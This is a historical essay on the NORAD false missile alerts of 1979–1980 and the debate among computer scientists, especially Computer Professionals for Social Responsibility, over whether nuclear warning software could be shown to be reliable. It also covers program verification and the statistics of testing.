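# NORAD Warning Failures in the 1980s Debate over Computer Reliability and Nuclear War

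## The missile warning system and its false alerts of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint US-Canadian command. Around 1980, its center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, assessed warnings of missile attack. On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, its computers falsely indicated to American command posts that a Soviet missile attack was under way. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off during the November alert, and bomber crews started their engines in June. Within minutes of each alert, officers had strong grounds to doubt it.

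The failures contributed to a long argument about how much nuclear forces should depend on computers. Computer scientists, especially members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US organization formed in 1981, argued that nobody could show that such a system was trustworthy. Officials replied that the people and independent sensors around the computers had caught every error. The dispute later spread to the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense program that followed President Reagan's speech of March 1983. Both sides repeatedly cited the same few events, and documents released since then contradict some of what they believed about those events.

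### From sensor to command post

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from off the coast took less. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the June alerts, pointed out in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that SLBMs could destroy many of the ground radars and command posts soon after the first detection, so the system had to do most of its work in the short time before that.

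Satellites provided the first warning, using infrared sensors to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Radars then searched for the missile itself. The Pave Paws radars watched for SLBMs off the east and west coasts, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with stations in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, could detect an ICBM about 15 minutes into its flight. The rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack is called dual phenomenology. It mattered because the satellites were bound to produce some false indications. Other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket plume, and a detector made less sensitive to exclude them might miss a real one.

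Four command posts used the data: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center in Maryland. SAC controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four posts, while every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analyzed the data and sent the results to the other posts. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD, but relied on NORAD alone for data from the BMEWS radars.

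When the data looked threatening or odd, the four posts conferred by telephone at one of three levels. A Missile Display Conference brought in the duty officers and was routine, happening many times a week. A Threat Assessment Conference added more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to help forces survive an attack. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president, but nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

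William Odom, a military aide in the White House, took part in a conference at the middle level. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the Pentagon had brought him into it at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 because one of three west coast radars indicated, with "high confidence", an SLBM that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer in the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. He added that he could have put the president on the line at once, but only with data too uncertain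 for any confident decision.

That episode was a false alarm, which is a sensor or computer indication that wrongly suggests an attack, even if someone quickly dismisses it. A false alert is a false alarm that reaches command posts and causes forces to raise their readiness. Contemporaries often used the two terms interchangeably.

The false alerts were dangerous because they could have led to launch on warning, which means firing retaliatory missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Unlike bombers sent up on a doubtful warning, missiles could not be called back. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, written for a professional readership, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) explained the case for the policy. Missiles on both sides had grown accurate enough to threaten silos and command centers, and a country that fired on warning would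 leave the attacker's warheads to explode on empty silos. The alternative was to ride out the attack and retaliate once there was positive proof of it. Some authors use "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning, while others use it for a launch after stronger confirmation, such as reports of actual explosions or agreement between redundant sensors.

### The test scenario of 9 November 1979

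On 9 November 1979 the NORAD display showed a mass raid that included more than 200 incoming submarine-launched ballistic missiles. NORAD was testing software on its live computers, and simulated attack data from the test scenario got into the regular warning display. From there the system automatically passed the data to other command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote an account for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with a covering note, *NORAD False Alarm*. The NORAD staff could not tell at first that the display was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had direct lines from the sensors, noticed that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars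 had detected no SLBMs. In less than six minutes the conference judged the warning false. By then air defense fighters had scrambled, ten by most accounts, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had taken off without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force.

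Newspapers reported that somebody had caused the 1979 alert by loading the wrong tape, and the story has lasted. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that a technician inserted a training tape by mistake and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's memorandum rules out the claim about the bomber crews. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD's commander told the Air Force in March 1980 that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. Borning therefore attributes the alert to "human operator error" with more certainty than the evidence supports.

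Brown's account may not be definitive. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning, that an "attack was underway". This is hard to reconcile with the warning being judged "spurious" within six minutes, and Brown was writing to reassure a president. In both accounts, the display convinced people at NORAD for a time.

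### The faulty chip of June 1980

The June alerts had a different origin. NORAD's main computer analyzed the sensor data. A minicomputer, acting as a communications multiplexer, then put the results into messages and sent them to the other command posts, where they appeared on the screens automatically. The minicomputer sent messages constantly, even when there was no attack, to show that the lines were open. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles.

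Then an integrated circuit in the multiplexer, a part that cost 46 cents, began to fail. It replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. In the usual binary codes the characters 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one bad output on a chip could turn a 0 into a 2. The fields that changed and the command posts that received the altered messages also varied at random. Those posts received the filler message as a well-formed report of a Soviet attack.

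Nothing later in the system caught the error. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), a memorandum that Brown sent to Carter in August, explains why. The system did have simple error checks, but the computers removed the check and later restored it as a message passed through the various machines. If a digit changed while the check was absent, the restored check would match the wrong digit and the error would go undetected. Brown added that simple checks would in any case have missed some bursts of errors like those of June, which is why NORAD later installed a stronger code.

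The officers best placed to spot the fault could not see it either, because NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no false data throughout. The crew in the mountain assumed that the other posts saw what they saw. Brown listed the circuit, the weak checks and the lack of any monitor on outgoing messages as three separate causes, and judged that removing any one would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner.

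A smaller false alert came first, on 28 May, when the SAC display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. No forces raised their readiness, and NORAD began a technical inquiry.

The chronology of 3 June comes from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's first memorandum to Carter on the June failures. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, the SAC display showed two SLBMs heading for the United States, and seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Less than two minutes after the first display, the SAC controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines, a precaution SAC took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs six minutes into the incident. At twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. The duty officer there called a Missile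 Display Conference, and his screen soon showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

He then raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which Hart and Goldwater described as a way to close the incident by making sure all parties knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also cued the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. In Washington, the president's emergency aircraft had taxied into position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown, and the watch officer held it there.

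Officers said they did not believe the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern expected of a real attack, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. The Threat Assessment Conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later. The crews had shut off their engines some time before but had stayed in the aircraft.

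NORAD set up its computers as they had been on 3 June, hoping to observe the fault as it happened, and added software meant to detect it. The lines to SAC were still live. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault returned, the new software did not stop it, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. Crews started their engines again. This time the Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference within two minutes, NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and the SAC alert ended 17 minutes after it began. NORAD then switched to its backup computer. Engineers never got the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, and in August Brown reported that the physical cause was still unknown.

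Many computer scientists would have read Borning's version of events, which the declassified papers correct in several places. He wrote that the chip had filled the missile field with "random digits", but the only digit was 2, in random places. He wrote that the messages had none of the standard error checks, but they had some, which the system defeated. The largest difference is that Borning has the alert canceled after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, while Brown's chronology gives 33 minutes. Officials seem to have encouraged the shorter figure. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, a wire report from that June, has both alerts lasting three minutes. In a second memorandum, *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the command centers had recognized the indications as false within two to three minutes. So the shorter figure is probably the time it took people to recognize that the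 display was wrong, and the longer one the time it took the forces to stand down. Borning could hardly have known this, because his main source was the public version of the senators' report, which gives most of the intervals only as "a brief period". In his first memorandum, Brown had urged that the Pentagon pursue its repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

The famous telephone call to Brzezinski probably also dates from June. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Odom called a third time, one minute before Brzezinski intended to telephone the president, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the November alert, and the National Security Archive at first dated the call to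 November. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June. That alert did begin in the middle of the night in Washington, Odom did listen in on the conference, and a circuit that wrote 2s in place of zeros could produce a number like 2,200.

### The official inquiries

On 20 June 1980, Senator John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate the false alerts. The committee printed the unclassified version of their report that October, and it became the standard public source. Hart, a liberal Democrat, and Goldwater, a conservative Republican, agreed that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. They also wrote that false alerts would happen again, and they noticed "an air of confusion" among the command posts after everyone had concluded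 that the data were wrong. They asked, but did not answer, whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived behind a stream of false data.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, followed in May 1981 with *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), its fourth report on the subject in under three years. The report was harsher in tone, and its summary claimed, without offering evidence, that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". It attributed the failures to faulty operating procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. It wrongly counted the 6 June alert among the Threat Assessment Conferences. A White House memorandum written on 6 June, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and NORAD's own chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), both place the alert below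 that level.

The two inquiries disagreed about the effect of federal purchasing rules. Hart and Goldwater blamed the rules for leaving NORAD with obsolete computers, and wanted an exemption from them. The GAO found no link between the rules and either the false alerts or the delays in modernization. The rules came from the Brooks Act, and Jack Brooks, the congressman it was named after, had requested the GAO's audit. That is a possible source of bias, although the GAO had already given its explanation for the delays in 1978.

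Critics cited the 427M program, the modernization of NORAD's computers, as often as the alerts themselves. The Air Force began the program in 1968 and expected a first working capability in 1976. By 1981 the date had slipped to November of that year, and the program was $80 to $100 million over budget. It comprised 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions. Eight contractors reported to four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had required NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, Honeywell machines that were not designed for real-time work. NORAD had to defer 49 warning requirements because it lacked computer capacity, and it spent nearly a quarter of its software effort adapting standard programs that did not suit the job. Before November 1979 it had asked for a separate computer for tests, but there was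 no money for one, so testing continued on the live system. NORAD afterwards acquired a separate test center, which cost $16 million.

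## How computer scientists entered the nuclear debate

Sheena Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* appeared in the *Harvard Crimson*, a student newspaper, in April 1981, before computer scientists had organized around the subject. Phillips, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, counted five false alerts in two years and concluded that the warning system was unreliable. She reported that between January 1979 and June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 148 because a display seemed to indicate a possible attack.

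In two of Phillips's five cases, the sensors had detected a real object that was hard to interpret. One was the falling rocket body of October 1979, and the other was a missile that a Soviet submarine launched in training on 15 March 1980. The other cases, the November and June alerts, came from NORAD's computers. From the Pacific Command's needless takeoff in June, Phillips inferred that human reactions were unreliable too, and she expected a crisis to strain them further. She worried that mistaken American preparations might provoke a Soviet launch, and she thought highly reliable communication links between the two countries would reduce the danger.

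Virginia Schaefer (1981) came to a more political conclusion in *‘Launch On Warning’* that November. Schaefer, a Boston peace activist, was writing for *Science for the People*, a left-wing science magazine. She treated the NORAD alerts as one episode in the history of Wimex, the network that linked 27 American command posts around the world. She wrote that an American warship came under fire during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war after a computer error kept warning information from reaching it. In 1978, a brief power cut disabled the network for over an hour during the Jonestown emergency in Guyana. She added that even the stronger error check NORAD installed after June 1980 could not catch every corrupted message.

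But Schaefer saw that people could accept all this and still disagree about policy. *The Economist* had called launch on warning "madness" after one of the false alerts, then recommended the MX, a large new missile that the Air Force proposed to shuttle between shelters. The physicist Richard Garwin conceded that some chance of error would always remain but still thought launch on warning was worth the risk. Schaefer opposed both the MX and launch on warning because she did not believe American land-based missiles needed protection from a Soviet first strike. She thought the technical faults could support that political argument but not replace it.

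Both writers reported that missile crews went on alert in November 1979, and Schaefer wrote that crews put launch keys into their slots during a low-level alert. Brown's memorandum to Carter, which neither writer could have seen, contradicts them.

### An organization of experts

The computer scientists who organized soon afterwards also had to choose between making a technical argument and a political one. According to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records* (2025), people from Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) formed a discussion group on PARC's computer message system in October 1981. The group adopted the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit early in 1983, so sources differ on the year it was founded.

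Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) to a general fear of nuclear war, which had grown with Ronald Reagan's election. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerized air defense system, and the Computer History Museum ranks him among the leading hardware designers of his generation. The military paid for much of American computer science. The group started at Xerox PARC, which was convenient because researchers knew it as a place where they could work without pressure to seek military funding. PARC's managers neither supported nor threatened the group. Elsewhere, a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost professional opportunities because they belonged to it.

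The founders of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) modeled it on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had shown how members of a profession could oppose nuclear war while still speaking as professionals. They also adopted its structure of local chapters. The Palo Alto chapter set the national agenda in the early years, and the others pursued their own interests. CPSR was largest in 1988–89, when it had 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members.

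In the summer of 1982, CPSR members were already debating whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends. Lucy Suchman, a co-director of the Palo Alto chapter, often led discussions about whether to call military computing wrong or to say only that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favored technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing, and his view largely prevailed in public. For example, an early statement for a San Jose newspaper warned that computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war by accident. CPSR's general statement still expressed a moral purpose, deploring the use of its members' skills to build weapons.

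CPSR's guidelines made its work primarily educational, and as a non-profit it could not lobby for specific legislation. It could still take sides, as it did in 1984 when it endorsed a lawsuit against launch on warning and its leaders published a critique of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence program.

Long afterwards, some founders still thought CPSR should comment only on problems its expertise qualified it to address, even when that counted against its own work. By 1991 much of that work concerned civil liberties online. Terry Winograd, a former president, objected that lawyers were producing most of it and that their arguments were legal and social. Ornstein agreed that CPSR's expertise did not qualify it to comment on most of these problems.

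### Seminars, physicians and a mailing list

In autumn 1982 Borning took part in a graduate seminar on computer reliability and nuclear war at the University of Washington. He began some of the research for his 1987 article there, and members of CPSR later helped him with it. In 1983 he lectured to the Stanford Arms Control and Disarmament Forum. According to the Stanford University Libraries catalog entry for the lecture, *Computer Reliability + Nuclear War*, he asked whether false alerts due to computer failure could trigger a nuclear war, and whether anyone could keep such a war "limited". He presented a preliminary version of the article to the fourth congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which printed parts of it in October 1984. A version for the computer trade appeared in *Computers and People* in 1985, and the article itself appeared in 1987 in the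 *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly of the main American computing society.

Doctors were also the first audience for the Madison chapter of CPSR. Eight people at the University of Wisconsin, seven in computer science and one in linguistics, wrote "Computer Unreliability and Nuclear War" for a workshop at a symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war, held on 15 October 1983. The finished paper is dated June 1984. It covers, in order, the military's existing uses of computers, the causes of unreliability, artificial intelligence, and the implications. Jeffrey Myers, one of the eight, recommended it to people who knew little about computing and gave anyone permission to reproduce it.

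Myers was writing to a new electronic mailing list, the *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, usually called RISKS. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, had started it in August 1985. Readers sent him accounts of computer failures and comments on them, and he edited these into issues. Neumann (1985) found the Madison paper too long to print, so he listed its section headings and told readers how to copy the file over the network.

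In the second issue, of 28 August, Neumann reported that a leak at a Union Carbide plant had injured 135 people after an operator misread the results of a program that was not yet set up to recognize the chemical. He also reported that a backup computer on the space shuttle had failed 25 minutes before a planned launch, though it had passed every test before the failure and worked again when tested afterwards. Engineers at NORAD had met the same difficulty with their faulty circuit. Much of the rest of the issue was about the Strategic Defense Initiative. One reader, Bob Carter, thought such debates belonged on an existing arms control list, but Neumann kept some of them because many subscribers could not follow every list.

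The RISKS forum was useful to the critics because military secrecy hid most of the evidence about warning systems, while civilian failures were open to inspection. But a collection of failures cannot establish a failure rate, because it leaves out the computers that worked. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that Neumann's announcement of the forum was one-sided and left out the risks of not using computers. Neumann agreed that not using them could also be dangerous, and told readers bothered by the one-sidedness to help correct it. A decade later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Mishaps Lead to Search for Failsafe Software* gave him and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson most of the credit for making computer accidents a cause célèbre among specialists.

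The film *WarGames* (1983) presumably reached far more people than any of these papers, but the evidence of its effect on public attention is thin. *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985) opened with its plot, in which a teenager breaks into a Pentagon computer and an officer has five minutes to decide whether the attack on his screen is real. Campbell called the film far-fetched in some respects, then listed eight actual incidents. In one, in February 1971, a NORAD operator mistakenly sent the coded message that ordered radio and television stations off the air, and cancelling it took forty minutes. Campbell evidently found the film a useful introduction to the subject, at least for readers of a university journal. The film came too late to have started the professional concern, because CPSR had chosen its name a year earlier. Campbell was also less accurate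 than the specialists, allowing an ICBM as much as two hours for a flight of about thirty minutes.

### Expertise or politics

In August 1985, on Stanford's electronic bulletin boards, McCarthy accused some computer scientists of "claiming an authority they do not possess". They had said that nobody could write and verify the programs for SDI without a series of nuclear wars for practice, and one had given "fundamental computer science reasons". McCarthy thought the press was right to take them as speaking for computer science itself. But the field, he wrote, had no accepted principles from which anyone could conclude that a mathematically possible program was impossible to write and debug. He suspected that they had exaggerated their authority to help a cause they supported on other grounds. A few days later he blamed partisanship, saying they had opposed American policy in so many areas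 that they automatically opposed any new initiative and then looked for arguments.

Neumann reprinted the exchange and the replies in RISKS. Peter Karp defended CPSR's approach on the Stanford boards. He argued that theory could not prove so complex a program correct, but did not show that such a proof was impossible. People therefore had to judge from experience how likely current methods were to produce software reliable enough for the stakes. Karp thought computer professionals were among the best people to make that subjective judgment. David Parnas, a software engineer who had recently resigned from an SDI advisory panel, replied that McCarthy was attacking a paper he had not read. Parnas had claimed only that nobody could know with confidence that the program met its specification, or that the specification was the right one. McCarthy had admitted that he did not know the literature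 on software engineering.

Karp's answer seems the better one for CPSR, though it concedes that computer science had not proved the task impossible. It relies instead on the kind of authority an engineer has in calling a bridge design unsafe, which outsiders can find harder to assess than a theorem. Physicists had an easier time in the same controversy. In *Speaking as scientists*, the historian Rebecca Slayton found that they discussed missile defense in terms of simple systems under fundamental physical laws, while computer professionals had to talk about complex systems and how people produce them.

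McCarthy was partly right about motives. The PARC group had begun by asking what computer professionals could do for nuclear disarmament, so for many members the politics came before the argument. But McCarthy himself hoped that SDI would work, and Karp teased him about admitting it. The charge also fits Parnas badly, since he had agreed to serve on the advisory panel and did not share all of CPSR's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research. If anything, the critics had a financial reason to support SDI, which would have paid for a great deal of computer science. Parnas wrote in his resignation letter that at the panel's first meetings he could see the dollar figures "dazzling everyone".

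Martin Moore, who had written software for destroying errant rockets at Cape Canaveral, reached the opposite conclusion about professional duty. He thought Parnas had done an invaluable service by publicizing the dangers. But he expected that some system would sooner or later have life-and-death power over the planet, and he feared that less capable people would do such work if the best stayed away.

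Whether a computer error leads to war depends on how a duty officer or a Soviet leader behaves during a false alert, and none of these men had special knowledge of that. At the end of his article, Borning called the threat of nuclear war a political problem that needed political solutions.

### The historians' verdict

Computer professionals were among the scientists who spoke out against the antiballistic missile plans of the late 1960s, before CPSR existed, according to *Who Speaks for Science?*, R&D World's report on a talk by Slayton. In Finn and DuPont's view, CPSR differed from other antinuclear groups because it questioned the reliability of the technology itself. They call its impact significant and its early technical arguments diligent, conservative and morally courageous, because members risked jobs and contracts by making them.

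Finn and DuPont's evidence better shows what CPSR was like than what it achieved. It comes from archives and from interviews with seven leading members, who had reason to remember its work favorably. Finn and DuPont write that CPSR's advocacy often had no clear results, and they do not credit it with changing any nuclear weapon or warning system. CPSR did not win over the whole profession either, since the military artificial intelligence program it opposed had broad support among computer scientists, including some at PARC. The most definite success they report involved an FBI plan to track people through its crime database. CPSR's president said in 1991 that a CPSR study had received public credit when the FBI dropped the plan.

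According to Finn and DuPont, arguments about software reliability lost much of their force after the Cold War. CPSR's membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995, and the organization dissolved in 2013. Finn and DuPont see its legacy mainly in the privacy groups it helped start, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

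## The case that warning computers cannot be shown reliable enough

In a 1987 article, Borning argued that it would be irresponsible for either superpower to adopt weapons and policies that assume that computers, such as those in a missile warning system, can work without failure. He claimed only "considerable doubt that adequate reliability can be achieved", and did not try to prove that the computers would fail. Most of his reasons support a slightly different conclusion, that nobody could know whether adequate reliability had been achieved.

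He argues that a warning system must meet a higher standard than any other computer system because its failure could help start a nuclear war. To meet that standard, designers must anticipate every circumstance in which people will use the system and specify what it should do in each, but nobody can foresee them all for a very complex system. Simulations and studies of possible failures help only in part, because designers test for the circumstances they have thought of. Only long use under real conditions exposes the others.

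A nuclear command system has to work during a crisis with both sides on high alert. Nobody could responsibly stage such crises as tests, and as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never been on high alert at the same time. The specification also kept changing as new weapons arrived, so experience with an older version was only a partial guide to the current one. Borning concluded that nobody had good grounds for confidence in the system during a crisis, when an error would matter most.

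He conceded that an isolated computer or operator error was probably not a primary risk of nuclear war at the time, and that ordinary good engineering could substantially improve the existing systems. They had plenty of room for improvement. In a 1977 exercise, only 38 percent of attempts to use the Wimex command network succeeded. But he argued that no number of such improvements could ensure that the system would always work.

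### Where the errors come from

Borning traced computer failures to the specification, the hardware, the design of hardware and software, coding, maintenance and operators. He considered errors in the specification the most pernicious, because the specification describes how a system connects with the outside world.

His example was the alarm of 5 October 1960. The early warning radar at Thule, Greenland, had detected the rising moon, and in his account the warning system at NORAD indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying what the system should do. Radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, far longer than one from a missile within range, so a program that did not allow for such late echoes could presumably register it as an echo from something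 much closer.

Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, told the story with different details in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper he wrote for a physicians' congress in Budapest. In his version, the Thule station indicated "a large contingent" of missiles, and officers at an informal conference used common sense. The system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith added that when people first recognized the problem, they tried to override the system but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

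The two versions are not independent. Both men cited Edmund Berkeley's book *The Computer Revolution*, and Smith, in his notes, traces Berkeley's account to newspaper stories from December 1960, at least eight weeks after the event. The versions agree that the moon was the cause, but the figure of 99.9 percent appears only in Borning's and deserves less trust. The moon is also an imperfect example for Borning's argument, since he acknowledged that routine operation would soon expose a problem of that kind. The iceberg is a better one because it was a coincidence that no designer would have put in a test.

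Borning's example of hardware failure was the collapse of the ARPANET, a Defense Department computer network, in October 1980. An unusual malfunction caused a high-priority process to run out of control and consume resources that other processes needed, and the whole network went down. Its designers had intended the software to prevent any single hardware fault from bringing down the network, which had run for several years before the problem appeared. The NORAD chip failure of June 1980 was also a hardware fault, but Borning thought one could equally call it a design error, because the design let the bad data through.

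A coding error had more serious practical effects in 1979, when operators shut down five nuclear reactors because of it. A program for predicting how well the reactors would survive earthquakes should have added up a set of numbers without regard to their signs. One subroutine kept the signs, so positive and negative values could cancel out. Borning was unsure whether even this counted as a coding error, because there was probably no separate specification for the program to contradict.

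A software fix delayed the first space shuttle launch. The shuttle had four primary computers running the same software and a fifth running a different backup system. Programmers had fixed a timing bug, but the fix created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when the crew switched the system on. A single computer would have had nothing to synchronize with, so the redundancy that protected the shuttle from a hardware failure also made this fault possible. Borning quoted a textbook estimate that 20 to 50 percent of fixes introduce a new error.

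People could also fail at simple tasks. The writer Daniel Ford asked General Paul Wagoner, who was in charge of NORAD's combat operations, to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon that officers would use to confer about an attack. Wagoner picked it up and nothing happened. He explained that he had not known to dial 0 for the operator.

Borning was especially suspicious of calculations that multiply the small failure probabilities of several safeguards to get a tiny overall probability. In 1975 a fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many redundant safety systems at once. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several safeguards people had assumed to be independent.

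In most of these computing cases, somebody found the error before it did great harm. This supports Borning's view that using a system reveals errors its designers missed, but an opponent could also argue from it that well-run systems tend to fail in ways people can recover from.

### What a proof proves

Program verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, was a possible alternative to endless testing. The Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it over a decade. Smith argued that such a proof could not have prevented the moon alarm.

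He explained why with a program for factoring numbers. Under the specification, the program must take a number C and produce numbers A and B whose product is C. A programmer writes it, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound and the answer satisfies the specification, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. If the programmer adds that rule, the program may return −1 and −14.

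Smith concluded that a proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the specification and the program, are consistent with each other. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness". Borning adopted the point.

Smith thought the deeper difficulty was that both descriptions depend on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. If the designers of an automatic traffic light model vehicles as objects with enough metal to trigger a detector in the road, a cyclist may wait at a red light that does not change. Logicians had a precise theory of how a program corresponds to a model, but nobody had a comparable one for how a model corresponds to the world. A proof about the 1960 warning system would have used a model that left out the moon. Smith made the same objection to simulations, which also test a program against a model.

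Including people in the system made its reliability even harder to prove. Designers could predict the system's behavior with more confidence if they excluded human intervention, but then nobody could override a mistake like the one at Thule. If they allowed intervention, they had to specify the system's behavior relative to its operators' actions. The proof would then tend to cover internal actions, such as raising the voltage on a wire, but people wanted to know that the system would launch a missile only if an attack was real.

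Smith still thought verification useful, because trying to write a proof forces programmers to state their assumptions and often exposes bugs. In 1985 verification worked only for programs of up to several hundred lines. Programmers have since verified much larger ones, but those proofs also show only that a program meets its specification.

The same argument might seem to rule out trusting bridges, since bridge calculations also concern a model, yet people still drive across them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software is different. A bridge designer can allow for errors in the model by making the structure stronger than the calculation requires, because a bridge that can carry a heavy load can usually carry a lighter one. Software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular combinations of events,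 and success with a difficult input does not guarantee success with an easier one. Its designer therefore often cannot define a safety margin, let alone add one.

The philosopher James Fetzer started an angrier dispute with "Program Verification: The Very Idea", published in the *Communications of the ACM* in September 1988, nineteen months after Borning's article. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process. People can learn what a physical process will do only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof.

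Ten computer scientists, including Peter Neumann and Nancy Leveson, protested in a joint letter to the magazine. Verification specialists usually replied that Fetzer had attacked a claim they did not make, since they already knew that a proof covers a mathematical description of a machine. Fetzer later returned to the limits of knowledge about computer systems in *Computer Reliability and Public Policy*, where he cited Borning's article alongside his own.

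Fetzer's point may have been obvious to specialists, but an official who hears that a program has been "proven correct" could easily miss it. It also complements Smith's point. The moon alarm came from a gap between the specification and the world, while in June 1980 the gap was between the program and the hardware. A proof that the multiplexer's software sent zeros would not have helped once the chip began writing 2s. Littlewood and Strigini added that proofs can contain mistakes. Finding a mistake in a proof does not show whether the program fails often or almost never.

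### How much testing would be enough

Without a proof that a warning system will work in the real world, evidence of its reliability has to come from use or from tests that resemble use. Borning noted briefly that statistical testing takes "prohibitively long" to show that errors are rare.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this chance equals 5 percent at about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true probability were higher than 3/n, a perfect record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. So 3/n is the largest p still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, and statisticians call it the 95 percent upper bound.

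The same bound applies to time, so after T years without a failure, the upper bound on the yearly failure rate is about 3/T. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free years, or 300 years with a hundred identical systems running at once. Even that rate allows about a 1 percent chance of failure in a century, so the standard is not excessive for something that might start a nuclear war.

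The actual record was far too short. When Borning published, the United States had operated missile warning radars for about 27 years and had never launched by mistake. By this method, that record rules out only rates above about one mistaken launch every nine years. Even this limit is generous, because it assumes that the system stayed the same and that the years were representative, although few of them included a severe crisis.

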